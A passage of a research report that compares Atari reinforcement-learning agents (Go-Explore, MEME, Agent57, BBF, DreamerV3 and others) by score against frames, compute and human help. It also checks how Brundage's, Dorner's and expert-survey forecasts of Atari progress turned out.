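| Human reference | | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Ape-X | None | 2,500 | −0.6 | 50 |
| DQfD | 12 to 39 minutes of recorded play | 4,638 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Ape-X DQfD, standard network | 12 to 39 minutes of recorded play | 29,384 | 3,997 | 100,747 |
| YouTube agent | Four or five videos | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |
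| Salimans and Chen | One 15-minute recording | 74,500 | | |

Unlike the other rows, the last row is not an average over many games. Salimans and Chen also warn that researchers had no standard way to test such agents. Their comparison lists a score of 41,098 for the YouTube agent on Montezuma's Revenge, well below the 58,175 that Aytar and colleagues report.

With demonstrations, an agent needs less luck but not necessarily less computation. Salimans and Chen trained on about 50 billion frames, more than twice as many as Ape-X used per game. They used 128 GPUs for two weeks, or about 1,800 GPU-days for one game, compared with ten for Rainbow.

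### Go-Explore: saved states and smaller images

Researchers can also help an agent without showing it any human play. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore, a method that produces its own demonstrations. They thought that agents rewarded for novelty failed on the hardest games for two reasons. Such an agent can wander away from a promising area and forget how to get back, and even when it tries to return, its random exploratory moves can knock it off a difficult route.

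Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached. It picks one, returns to it by loading a saved state of the emulator, and makes up to 100 random moves, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous move each time. It adds any new places to the archive. This phase uses no neural network. It produces lists of moves that work only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way, so a second phase trains a network on the best lists, using Salimans and Chen's method of working backwards and adding random variation.

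Loading saved states spares the agent from replaying the whole route each time, and Ecoffet and colleagues estimate that it cut the number of emulated steps at least tenfold. People disagree about whether this should be allowed. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that most practical uses of reinforcement learning will involve training in a simulator, and that if the finished agent is reliable under unpredictable conditions, it doesn't matter how predictable its training was. That is a good argument for using the method, but it doesn't make the scores comparable with those of agents that had to start from the beginning after every game.

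The second kind of help concerns how Go-Explore identifies new places. It can't store every screen separately, so it shrinks each image and treats screens that then look the same as one place. In 2019 the researchers used greyscale images of 11 by 8 pixels, a size they found by trying many settings. Such small images work in Montezuma's Revenge because each room fills the screen and stays still, so a few pixels are enough to show roughly where the player is. They would probably work less well in a game where the view keeps moving. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes a later version that adjusts the image size automatically for each game, so researchers don't have to tune it by hand.

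They also gave Go-Explore knowledge of particular games. For Montezuma's Revenge, they wrote small programs that read the player's position, room, level and keys from the screen, and Go-Explore used this information to tell places apart. A third version had the same knowledge but could not load saved states, so it had to learn to return to places it had already reached.

| Version of Go-Explore (2020) | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
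|---|---|---|
| Shrunken images, saved states | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Game knowledge, saved states | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Game knowledge, no saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

Game knowledge multiplied the score by about 40 on Montezuma's Revenge and 15 on Pitfall!. The resulting Montezuma's Revenge score is above the human world record of 1.2 million. The version without saved states was still improving when its training ended, so the last two rows may overstate how much the saved states helped.

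Go-Explore has no Atari-57 median either. Its first phase found move lists that beat the human reference on all 55 games the researchers tried. They ran the compute-intensive second phase, which trains agents, on only 11 games, and the agents beat the reference on all of them. For most games, each agent took about 30 billion frames, with ten first-phase runs of 2 billion each to supply the move lists and 10 billion for the second phase.

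### Does less human help mean more progress?

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, proposed that, other things being equal, the more human input a given level of performance requires, the less AI progress it demonstrates. Brundage cited DQN as an impressive result because nobody adjusted its settings for each game or told it what to look for on the screen. The quality of the input also matters, so a system that a non-expert can apply to a new problem shows more progress than one that needs a graduate student. Brundage did not mean that human involvement is bad in general.

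The relationship that Brundage calls "inversely proportional" can't be calculated, because there is no common unit for twenty minutes of recorded play, a program that detects rooms and a well-chosen image size. The principle can still rank some results. The YouTube agent scored higher than DQfD on all three hard games, even though its videos didn't record the players' actions and weren't made to train an agent. By Brundage's standard, it shows more progress on those games.

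Agent57 passed the human reference on all 57 games, including these three, without demonstrations or saved states. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues describe the YouTube agent and Go-Explore as ways to "side-step the exploration problem". Agent57 clearly did something that DQfD did not, because it found the rewards itself. But the agents also differed in how they were trained and tested. Agent57 trained on up to 90 billion frames per game. Ecoffet and colleagues, who tested Go-Explore with sticky actions, also object that Agent57's developers tested it under easier, mostly deterministic conditions.

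Agent57 also had human input. Its developers designed the reward it receives for novelty, and they knew which games earlier agents had played badly. Brundage counts algorithm design separately, as a cause of progress rather than as help with a particular result. That distinction is useful, but it is blurry when researchers design an algorithm with a few known games in mind.

The larger difficulty is that demonstrations are often easy to obtain. DQfD's recordings average about 24 minutes per game, and the agent without them took 83 million steps to catch up. Even if each step was a single frame, that is 16 days of continuous play. Hester and colleagues had in mind problems such as running a data centre, where there is no accurate simulator and early mistakes have real consequences. Records of how people or older software ran the system often exist already, and it would make little sense to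 ignore them.

Whether to exclude human demonstrations depends on what the score is meant to measure. A test of how well a program can discover a solution has to exclude them, because demonstrations contain the solution. For predicting how soon machines will be able to do a job, excluding them could make progress look slower than it is, since a company automating the job would use whatever recordings it had of people doing it.

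### Agents that start with knowledge

Some recent agents learn mainly from recordings. Gato, a DeepMind model, handles text, images and control tasks with a single network design, and JAT is an open-source version of it that learned Atari from recorded expert play. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to improve JAT's play without retraining it. When JAT's choice of action is uncertain, the method gives it several slightly altered copies of the screen and takes a vote on the action. A small added network also learns from the result of each game and adjusts JAT's choices.

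This raised the human-normalised score over 57 games from 97% to 107%, with gains on 47 of them. Zang and colleagues do not say whether these are means or medians. JAT started from examples of good play, whereas older agents had to discover how to play each game, so a score of 107% does not show that AI has gone back a decade, even though it would fall between DQN and Prioritized Dueling, both from 2015, on the curve of best medians. A count of JAT's own training would also omit the experience behind those examples, which could be billions of frames if the experts were themselves trained agents.

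Language models make the comparison even harder. Aytar and colleagues note that a person sees at once that a skull means danger and that a key opens a door. A model trained on text from the web may have learned this too, and its training data may include guides to Montezuma's Revenge that describe the route room by room. If such a model scored well after an hour of play, a chart of score against frames would show an enormous gain in sample efficiency. Part of that gain would come from what people had already written about the game, and nobody knows how many frames of play that writing is equivalent to.

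## Which comparisons hold the resources fixed?

No common comparison of Atari agents holds every resource fixed. Researchers can compare agents' scores after the same amount of play, compare how much play each agent needs to reach a given score, or plot scores against the resources used. Comparisons that measure only frames let an agent use more computation on each frame. Plotting scores against other resources avoids this problem but requires data that most papers don't report.

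### Equal amounts of play

Researchers usually give agents equal experience by limiting each one to 200 million frames. This limit excludes Agent57, which used 90 billion, but the median score still rose from Rainbow's 223% in 2017 to Muesli's 1,077% in 2021. Fan would also count toward the limit any frames that an agent uses to train a model of the game.

Atari 100k, a much stricter test, dates from 2019. The agent gets 100,000 actions per game, each lasting four frames, for a total of 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. That is a 500th of the usual budget and about as long as the human tester practised. The test covers 26 of the 57 games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes these 26 as games that don't require advanced exploration or memory.

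Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, compared their own agent, which has nothing to do with the stock exchange, with four others on Atari 100k:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, adapted for short training | 54% | 29% | 35% |
| SPR | 65% | 42% | 43% |
| MR.Q | 91% | 40% | 41% |
| NASDAQ | 93% | 34% | 42% |
| DreamerV3 | 125% | 49% | 54% |

SPR and MR.Q learn to predict how their internal summary of the game will change, while NASDAQ predicts the next screen. These extra tasks give the network something to learn from even when the agent scores no points. DreamerV3 has the highest score in every column, but its network has about 200 million parameters (adjustable numbers), 40 times as many as NASDAQ's. The order of the others depends on the summary statistic. NASDAQ is far ahead of SPR on the mean but behind it on the median.

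EfficientZero, a 2021 extension of MuZero, was the first agent to achieve a median score above the human reference of 100% on Atari 100k. Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF) also beat that reference in 2023, using a large network that it updates very often.

Feigenbaum and colleagues tried to improve BBF by training five copies of its network and averaging their estimates. With so little play to learn from, each copy's estimates are noisy, and averaging cancels some of the noise. They called the result MeanQ-BBF. To check whether sheer size would do as well, they also tested a single BBF network five times as wide:

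| Agent | Interquartile mean | Parameters | GPU time relative to BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 84% | 39 million | 1 |
| BBF, widened | 72% | 210 million | 14.03 |
| MeanQ-BBF | 96% | 195 million | 8.11 |

All three agents played the same number of frames, so a chart of scores on Atari 100k would show the rise from 84% to 96% but not that the extra 12 points took eight times as much computation. Computation rises faster than the number of copies because each copy's training targets use estimates from all five, so each update needs 25 sets of estimates where BBF needs one. The widened network used even more computation and did worse, so MeanQ-BBF's gain came from how it used the computation, and not just from the amount.

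The gain is also modest, since MeanQ-BBF beat BBF on only 15 of the 26 games. The 84% is below BBF's best result because BBF does best with eight updates per action, and Feigenbaum and colleagues had enough compute for only two.

Eight updates per action is 32 times DQN's rate of one update every four actions. The retuning that made Rainbow more than ten times as efficient also relied mainly on updating more often. Dorner took such results as a sign of new interest in training with little play, not of new ideas about how to do it.

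The other weakness of Atari 100k is its choice of games. Agent57's developers singled out ten games as especially hard, and only three of them, Freeway, Pong and Private Eye, are among the 26 listed in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Skiing are missing. Kapturowski and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn some of the hard games from scratch in two hours, and point out that the tight limit encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easier.

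Even 200 million frames can be too few for progress on a hard game to appear in the score. In the first fifth of its training on Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned one skill for crossing a deadly puddle and another for getting past holes in the ground. But Lintunen and Machado report that it never scored above zero, so a table of results at 200 million frames does not show these skills.

Results on the 26 games are not always comparable, either. The BatchNorm paper trains agents for 5 million frames, 12.5 times the Atari 100k allowance. It also takes its human reference scores from Mnih and colleagues, whereas *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) takes them from Wang and colleagues. The stated source isn't always reliable. Lu and colleagues credit their reference scores to Mnih and colleagues, but their Boxing score of 12.1 is the figure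 in Wang and colleagues' table.

### Play needed to reach a fixed score

Kapturowski and colleagues wanted an agent that could play all 57 games, so they compared how many frames MEME and Agent57 each needed to beat the human reference score on every game. MEME trained for a billion frames per game and reached that target within 390 million. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames per game, 200 times as many.

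The saving varied enormously from game to game:

| Saving in frames, MEME compared with Agent57 | |
|---|---|
| Smallest (Road Runner) | 9 times |
| Median game | 35 times |
| Mean over the 57 games | 63 times |
| Largest (Skiing) | 721 times |

Someone training an agent on one typical game could expect MEME to need about 35 times fewer frames than Agent57, not 200 times fewer. The 200-fold figure compares each agent's slowest game, which was different for each. Agent57's slowest game was Skiing. MEME needed 721 times fewer frames there and passed the reference after about 108 million, so its slowest game, which took 390 million, must have been a different one. Private Eye, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge were among the last games in which each agent passed the reference.

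The two changes described earlier, training all 32 policies on every episode and passing new information through the network faster, account for only part of the saving. MEME also learns more from old recordings. When Agent57 learns from a stretch of past play, it tends to discard what happened after any action that it would no longer choose. MEME keeps using what follows if the recorded action's estimated value is close to that of the action it currently rates highest. A distant reward can then affect the estimated values of earlier actions, which helped most in games where points are rare.

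The action a network rates highest can change often during training, even when the alternatives are almost equally good. To smooth out these changes, MEME also trains an extra output to imitate its own recent choices. Its network is deeper, and it rescales its errors so that policies with large rewards don't dominate the training of the others.

Kapturowski and colleagues removed the main changes one at a time and retrained the agent on eight games. They measured the area under each learning curve, which increases with both the final score and the speed of learning. The rescaling mattered less than the other changes, perhaps because some of those changes also keep training stable.

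The researchers had used the same eight games, including Skiing, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, to choose MEME's settings. The largest saving, on Skiing, therefore came from a game they had tuned for. MEME needed fewer frames on all 57 games, so this doesn't undermine the overall result, but savings that large may be hard to repeat on a new game.

The choice of target matters even more. If the target had been Agent57's final median of 1,933%, MEME would have shown no saving, because it had reached only 1,185% when its training ended at a billion frames. Dorner's doubling times for efficiency also vary with the target, from 10 to 18 months.

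A comparison at a fixed score also depends on which resource it measures. MEME replays each piece of experience six times on average, more often than Agent57 does, so its saving in computation is probably smaller than its saving in frames. The paper's headline comparison covers only frames.

### Plotting scores against costs

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed keeping the whole trade-off in view. They list eight resources that an AI system may need: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation (for example, teaching a robot), computation, network facilities and time. If a user could put a price on each one, a single formula would rank all systems:

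value to the user = benefit of the performance − sum of the costs of the resources

Users value the same resources differently. A large company may pay for much more computation to get a slightly better result, while a student with one computer may have no use for that result. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore suggest plotting performance against resources used to find the Pareto front, the systems that no other system beats on both. An advance then counts as progress if it moves the front in a region that at least some users care about.

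Kapturowski and colleagues' comparison has enough data for a small example, with frames as the only cost. The 5th percentile shows how agents do on their weakest games:

| Agent | Frames per game | Median | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEME | 200 million | 848% | 100% |
| Muesli | 200 million | 1,077% | 15% |
| MuZero Reanalyse | 200 million | 1,006% | 28% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 1,185% | 119% |
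| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 0% |
| Agent57 | 90 billion | 1,933% | 116% |

If performance is measured by the median, the front consists of Muesli, the longer MEME run and MuZero. Agent57 is not on it because MuZero got a higher median from fewer frames. If performance is measured by the 5th percentile, only the two MEME runs are on the front, and MuZero comes last.

A front also contains the other two kinds of comparison. It shows the best score at 200 million frames, and the fewest frames that any agent needed to reach a chosen score. But the points must all measure the same thing. Dorner's plot of frames against scores uses 26 games for results below 10 million frames and 57 games above that, so its two ends are not strictly comparable.

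For Atari, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues took 20 sets of results, most of them from Eckersley and Nasser's notebook, and plotted scores against computation. Three methods dominated the Pareto front. One was Reactor, a 2017 agent designed to learn from less play. Another was evolution strategies, which tries many random variations of a network and shifts towards the ones that score well; this entry trained for an hour. The third was a simple linear method that predates DQN. A low-scoring method can stay on the front for years if no other method matches its score with less computation.

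They joined the points on the front with straight lines, reasoning that a user could train one agent on half the games and another on the other half, and get a score and resource use midway between the two. This works for a mean score but not in general for a median, because the middle game of such a mixture could have almost any score between the extremes.

The larger problem was missing information. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues made a table of what the papers reported about each set of results. They treated network facilities and time as not applicable, which left six resources and the score, or 140 cells for the 20 results. By a count of that table, 62 cells were blank and another 29 were only partly filled. None of the papers reported the hardware, even in part. The papers reported data and scores much more fully. Outside those two rows, only 10 of 100 cells were complete.

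Computation was one of the two quantities on the plot, and most of its values were the rough estimates mentioned earlier. An error in an estimate could wrongly place an agent on the front or leave it off, so the plot is better evidence of how little researchers reported than of which agent made the best trade-off between the two.

Even with perfect data, a Pareto front does not give a single number for progress. Counting more resources makes this worse. An agent that uses less of any one resource than all its rivals can't be beaten on everything, however badly it plays, so with eight resources most agents might end up on the front. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accept this, and even value some systems slightly below the front. Such a system can be valuable if it lets users trade score against resource use more easily, or if it works very differently from the leaders, in case the leading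 approach stalls.

### Agents for one desktop computer

Some recent papers give much better information about the resources used, partly because the researchers set out to reduce them. Clark and colleagues developed BTR with RISE, a 2025 agent with a form of memory that takes little compute. They trained it for 200 million frames in 20 hours on a desktop computer with a 24-core processor and one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers. The agent's median was 613%, and it beat the human reference on 50 of the 57 games. Rainbow had trained for ten days on one GPU and reached a median of 223%, under easier test conditions.

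The 20 hours are for one game. Training on all 57 would keep the desktop busy for 47 days, and Clark and colleagues trained three times on each game. They did those runs on H100s, which are data-centre GPUs, at 27 hours each. They also list times for the same training on other machines:

| Hardware | Hours per game |
|---|---|
| Desktop with RTX 4090 | 20 |
| H100 server | 27 |
| A100 server | 29 |
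| L4 server | 51 |
| V100 server | 57 |
| Quadro RTX 8000 server | 70 |

The slowest machine took 3.5 times as long as the fastest to train the same agent for the same number of frames. A training time therefore means little unless the paper names the hardware. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) reports average times of about 149 to 162 hours for three agents on V100s in its Atari-57 experiments. BTR with RISE took 57 hours on the same type of GPU.

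Testing can also take longer than training when an agent plays well, because many games then run until the 30-minute limit. Clark and colleagues found that testing on 100 full games at a time, as Machado and colleagues had done, would have lengthened some runs from 23 hours to more than 120, so they used a lighter test that ran alongside training.

The hours and frames don't include the large collection of photographs that RISE's ready-made image-recognition network had already learned from. Clark and colleagues tested how much this mattered by replacing the network's output with simple shrunken images on five games. The agent did somewhat worse but still beat the version without RISE, so most of the benefit doesn't seem to come from the photographs. Such checks are valuable because nobody has a good way to convert photographs into an equivalent number of frames.

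Researchers have also run desktop agents on shorter tests, but the training times are harder to match with the scores. Liu and colleagues found that NASDAQ trained faster than DreamerV3 on a single RTX 4090. However, they timed the agents on a simulated running task, not Atari, and shrank DreamerV3 to about the size of the other agents for the timing. The DreamerV3 that scored 125% on Atari 100k was full-sized. The paper doesn't report training hours for the runs that produced the Atari scores, so we can't plot the two agents' Atari scores against hours.

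MeanQ-BBF's results are easier to use for comparing agents at fixed resources, because Feigenbaum and colleagues measured both scores and GPU time for the same three agents on the same test. MeanQ-BBF scores higher than BBF for the same number of frames, but BBF may be the better choice for someone who pays for GPU time by the hour.

To compare agents at equal amounts of play, readers need to know the number of frames, the list of games, the number of updates per frame and anything the agent learned beforehand. To compare them at equal scores, readers need the full learning curve for every game, because a table of final scores doesn't show when an agent passed a given level. To plot score against compute, they need the type of hardware and the training time for the runs that produced the scores.

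All three methods also need to count the compute used in experiments before the final runs. Papers rarely report this, but Clark and colleagues do. Their experiments took 17,373 GPU-hours, of which 4,617 (27%) went to the runs behind the 57-game result. Most of the rest went to testing alternative designs and to runs on other collections of games.

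## Did forecasts drawn from the curve come true?

The one-year forecasts for 2017 came true, but only because developers began training agents with far more gameplay and hardware. Brundage predicted that the best median would reach 300% to 500% by the end of that year, and Ape-X reached 434%. The best agent with the older training budget reached 223%, below that range. Longer extrapolations have failed. If the trend at 200 million frames had continued, the best median would have been about 8,900% by October 2026, roughly eight times the highest score in the published comparisons.

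### The forecast for 2016

In April 2016 Brundage plotted the best mean and median scores so far and drew a straight line and an exponential curve through each set. The straight line assumes that the score gains the same number of points every year, and the exponential curve assumes that it grows by the same percentage. In May he used the range between the two median projections as a forecast. He wrote that if Atari progress was fairly predictable, the best median under no-op starts would be around 190% to 250% by the end of the year.

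The following January, Brundage judged this forecast about right because two new DeepMind papers had medians near the bottom and the top of the range. That looks generous, because the year-end record under the no-op starts he had specified was outside the range whether or not agents tuned for each game count. The higher median he cited was probably UNREAL's 250%, which was measured under human starts. Under no-op starts UNREAL scored 331%, above the range. Brundage's later rules would exclude UNREAL because it was tuned game by game, and without it the no-op record was still Prioritized Dueling's 172%, below the range.

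### The forecasts for 2017

The new results made Brundage think that the median was growing exponentially, so he set his next range higher. He attached a confidence to each forecast, meaning the probability he gave it of coming true:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Result | Result with 2016's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median between 300% and 500% | 80% | True (434%) | False (223%) |
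| Best median between 400% and 500% | 60% | True (434%) | False (223%) |
| Best mean between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | True (above 1,500%) | False |

The wider median range allowed for either linear or exponential growth, and the narrower one required exponential growth. He gave the mean a wide range because he was unsure how fast it was growing from its latest value of 877%. He also warned that scores would eventually level off because testers limit the length of each game. He thought someone who knew the 57 games well could estimate the upper limit, but he had not tried.

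Ape-X's result only just met the deadline. Brundage cited it in his review of 4 January 2018, but Dorner dates the agent to its March 2018 preprint. If the forecasts had required a preprint by the end of December 2017, Rainbow's 223% would have been the record and both median forecasts would have failed.

Brundage asked Bellemare, who had led the work on the Arcade Learning Environment, to help judge the results. Bellemare agreed that Ape-X had the best scores available, but he thought comparing it with earlier agents was not a very informative way to judge progress in the technology, because "it's more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". If agents had to use the same compute, he would have marked all three forecasts false, although he saw significant progress on each measure. Even the high mean scores came from agents trained on 300 million frames, when 100 or 200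 million was typical.

Bellemare also offered the counterargument that there is a case for making these methods work on large distributed systems. Ape-X supports this, because Horgan and colleagues had to redesign the training process before extra processors helped much.

Whether Ape-X should count depends on what the forecast is for. A forecast of what AI will be able to do by a certain date should include growth in resources, because developers will use whatever they can afford, but an estimate of how quickly learning methods are improving should hold resources fixed. Brundage had written only "best median", so he was right to mark the forecasts true. He added that readers who ignored the extra compute might overestimate the progress.

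The forecast's success is still weak evidence for extrapolation. Brundage based his lines mostly on scores from agents trained on 200 to 250 million frames per game, so they did not account for the hundredfold increase in frames that made the forecast come true. Without that increase, progress was slower than he expected. He guessed that Rainbow might have passed 300% with longer training or a few more improvements, and LASER reached 431% with 200 million frames, but not until 2019.

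### The Brier score

Brundage graded the year's forecasts, including several on other subjects, with the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast made with 80% confidence adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum if it comes true and 0.8² = 0.64 if it fails. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25, whatever happens.

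| Forecast | Confidence | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 300% to 500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Median of 400% to 500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Mean of 1,500% to 4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| A3C's Atari score with 5% of its frames | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Over 120% on Labyrinth, another DeepMind test | 60% | True | 0.16 |
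| Impressive progress in reusing skills on new tasks | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| The same, using one of two named methods | 60% | Not counted | 0.36 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeat of the Go program AlphaGo | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| Deep learning in a top-three StarCraft program | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |

The squared gaps add up to 2.6825, and dividing by twelve gives 0.22, the score Brundage published. But he had decided not to count the forecast about two named methods, since it could only come true if the one above it did. His sum includes it anyway, as a failure. Without it the score is slightly better:

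2.3225 / 11 = 0.21

If the three forecasts about Atari scores are marked false, as Bellemare would have done at equal compute, their squared gaps rise from 0.36 to 1.36 in total:

3.3225 / 11 = 0.30

That is worse than saying 50% every time.

The confidence levels were reasonable. They add up to 7.75, so about eight of the eleven forecasts should have come true, and seven did. Only four would have come true at equal compute. But eleven forecasts are too few to establish much, and the two median forecasts both depended on the same number.

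Brundage concluded that his extrapolations had done better than his forecasts based on expert opinion or on how fashionable a research area was. The forecasts' accuracy scores, where lower is better, support him only if Ape-X counts. His three forecasts of Atari scores average 0.12 and the other eight average 0.25. If only results at equal compute count, the average for the three rises to 0.45.

Brundage later thought his Montezuma's Revenge forecast had relied too much on a few experts who were optimistic about AI. One training run in 2016 had already scored well over 120% on the game, but the method did not do so reliably when researchers changed the random starting point or the settings.

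### The trend to 2026

Dorner's growth rate allows a much longer test. He found that the best median at 200 million frames had doubled about every 23 months, and the last agent on that curve was MuZero Reanalyse, with 731% in November 2019. October 2026 is 83 months later:

731% × 2^(83/23) = 731% × 12.2 ≈ 8,900%

| Date | Median on the trend | Best median in published comparisons |
|---|---|---|
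| November 2019 | 731% | 731% |
| During 2021 | 1,100% to 1,600% | 1,077% (Muesli) |
| September 2022 | 2,000% | 1,077% |
| December 2025 | 6,600% | 1,077% |
| October 2026 | 8,900% | 1,077% |

The trend held up fairly well at first. It reaches Muesli's score of 1,077% in about December 2020, so Muesli was at most a year late. After that, the record stopped rising. Kapturowski and colleagues reported 848% for MEME in 2022, and the highest median in Clark and colleagues' 2025 comparison was DreamerV3's 833%. Clark and colleagues used sticky actions, which make the games harder. But MEME lost only 17 points under sticky actions, so the test conditions can't explain an eightfold gap from the trend. A rise from 731% to 1,077% in 83 months is equivalent to doubling about every 12 years.

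The faster trend, for agents with no limit on frames, is off by much more. Doubling MuZero's November 2019 score of 2,041% every 12 months would have given about 247,000%.

Dorner did not forecast either of these numbers. He warned that extrapolating from a short period could mislead. One of his examples was a simulated walking robot. If the number of frames it needed to learn to walk kept falling at the measured rate, within six and a half years it would need only one, which is almost certainly impossible.

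### Games with a maximum score

One possible reason for the gap is that some games have a highest possible score, which becomes a fixed percentage on the human-normalised scale. A perfect game of Pong ends 21 to 0. With the random and human scores that Lu and colleagues list, the ceiling is

(21 − (−20.7)) / (14.6 − (−20.7)) = 41.7 / 35.3 = 118%

| Game | Random | Human | Maximum | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
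| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 21 | 118% |
| Bowling | 23 | 161 | 300 | 201% |
| Tennis | −24 | −8 | 24 | 300% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 100 | 833% |

A perfect score in Pong is less than a seventieth of the 8,900% that the trend implies. The best agents in Clark and colleagues' table already score at or near the maximum in Pong, Boxing and Tennis.

A few games with low maximum scores can't stop the median from rising, because it can exceed any level that at least 29 of the 57 games can exceed. But each of these games will always be one of the 28 below the median, so any further rise has to come from the other games.

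DreamerV3, for example, has a median of 832.5%, which is its score on Boxing, where it earned the maximum 100 points. It did better on 28 games and worse on the other 28. If it improved enough on one of its weaker games to overtake Boxing, its median would rise to at most 849%, its score on Seaquest, the next game up. To reach a median of 8,900%, it would have to score at least that much on 29 games. It did so on three: Atlantis, Chopper Command and Time Pilot.

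Human world records also suggest that 8,900% was never realistic. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the paper that introduced DreamerV3, gives the records a median of 3,716%. The trend passes that level in about May 2024 and is more than twice as high by October 2026, even though many record holders played for far longer than agents are allowed to.

However, score ceilings do not explain why the record stopped at 1,077%. Agents trained on billions of frames had already passed 2,000%, and Lin noted in 2025 that no agent had yet averaged even 80% of the human records. Nobody seems to have calculated the highest median possible in 30-minute games, although Brundage thought someone could estimate it, so it is unclear how much higher the median could go.

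### Researchers' other goals

The stronger explanation for the median's stop at 1,077% is that researchers lost interest in raising it. Dorner had noticed the change by 2020, when the main advances were aimed at beating the human reference on all 57 games. Later work moved further from the median, towards the hardest games and training with fewer resources. For example, Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with other agents that learn from a single stream of experience. Such agents can't play hundreds of games in parallel, the method that raised scores so much in 2017 and 2018.

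Some researchers now use Atari to test vision-language models, which handle both images and text. *AtariBench* (2026) tests them on 20 of the games. On 16 of these, it also tests reinforcement-learning agents, each trained on a single game, and those agents came first on 14. The games in this comparison last 30 seconds, which is too short to reach the very high scores that produce a high median. Even a large improvement by the vision-language models would therefore not add a data point to the old curve.

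A real slowdown may also have contributed. If raising the median had become harder after 2021, researchers would have had good reason to turn to other goals, and the published scores would look the same. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to train a current method within the standard budget, aiming for the highest possible median.

### What experts expected in 2016

Forecasts drawn from a curve can be compared with expert opinion. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences answered survey questions about when AI would reach various milestones (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*). One milestone was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. The question was when this would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced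 laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

The median answers were a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. Other ways of combining the same answers give different dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. This put the 50% date 8.8 years after the survey, in early 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used the median parameters of the individual curves and got a 50% date of late 2033.

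Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 games in March 2020, five years before the earliest of these dates. A new group of researchers, surveyed five or six months before Agent57's result, still put the 50% date at 2024. The median Atari score would not have helped them much, since only the lowest-scoring games were still below the human reference.

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argued in *Atari early* (2020) that Agent57 had probably met the survey's milestone. The human scores for at least 49 of the games came from a professional tester, and as far as she could tell, the agent used no game-specific knowledge. The milestone required "all Atari games", and there are hundreds more than 57. But Bellemare and colleagues had drawn 50 of the 57 at random from a list of 123 suitable games, so a method that can learn these can probably learn most of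 the rest.

She also had doubts. She did not know how good the testers were, and a quick online search turned up higher scores for some games. Only 19 people had answered the version of the question that produced the 10% estimate for 2021. A single early result also would not show that the estimate was wrong, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

Two later reviewers disagreed with Grace that Agent57 had met the milestone. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, marked it as not met by February 2023. So did the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, but he describes the task in his table as beating "the best human Atari players". Agent57 would fail that test, because its scores are well below the world records in many games. The survey asked only about professional testers, so Grace's judgment fits its wording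 better.

Whether Agent57 counts as meeting the milestone affects how accurate the experts look. Levermore gave their forecasts for 32 milestones a Brier score of 0.21, counting the Atari milestone, to which they had given a 10% chance, as not met. If Agent57 did meet it, the squared error for that forecast rises from 0.01 to 0.81 and the overall score becomes 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The experts were not too cautious in general, though. *Forecasting AI Progress* calculates that they expected about four milestones to be met by the start of 2022, and it counts only two as met, Agent57's and one in poker.

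Respondents in 2022 put the all-games milestone at 2027, later than the 2016 group had. They also gave 2027 for winning at poker, which Alexander counts as achieved in 2019, so their Atari answer doesn't show that they had examined Agent57 and found it lacking. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, kept all the old questions in their 2023 survey, whether or not they thought AI had already reached the milestones.

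The 2016 survey's second Atari milestone was to beat human novices on half of the games after only 20 minutes of play. The averaged forecast gave this a 50% chance by early 2023, and both Levermore and Alexander marked it as not met. EfficientZero came close in 2021, when its median passed 100% on the 26 games of Atari 100k. It had more than five times as much play as the milestone allows, but its scores were measured against a practised tester's, and a novice's would have been easier to beat.

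## What does the curve show about whether AI progress is predictable?

The Atari curve gives weak support for forecasting a year ahead and very little for forecasting further ahead or predicting other abilities. Treating it as proof that AI progress is predictable usually means accepting four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: the past curve looks smooth, short extrapolations of it work, they work because learning methods improve steadily, and other AI abilities would behave the same way.

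### Does the past curve look smooth?

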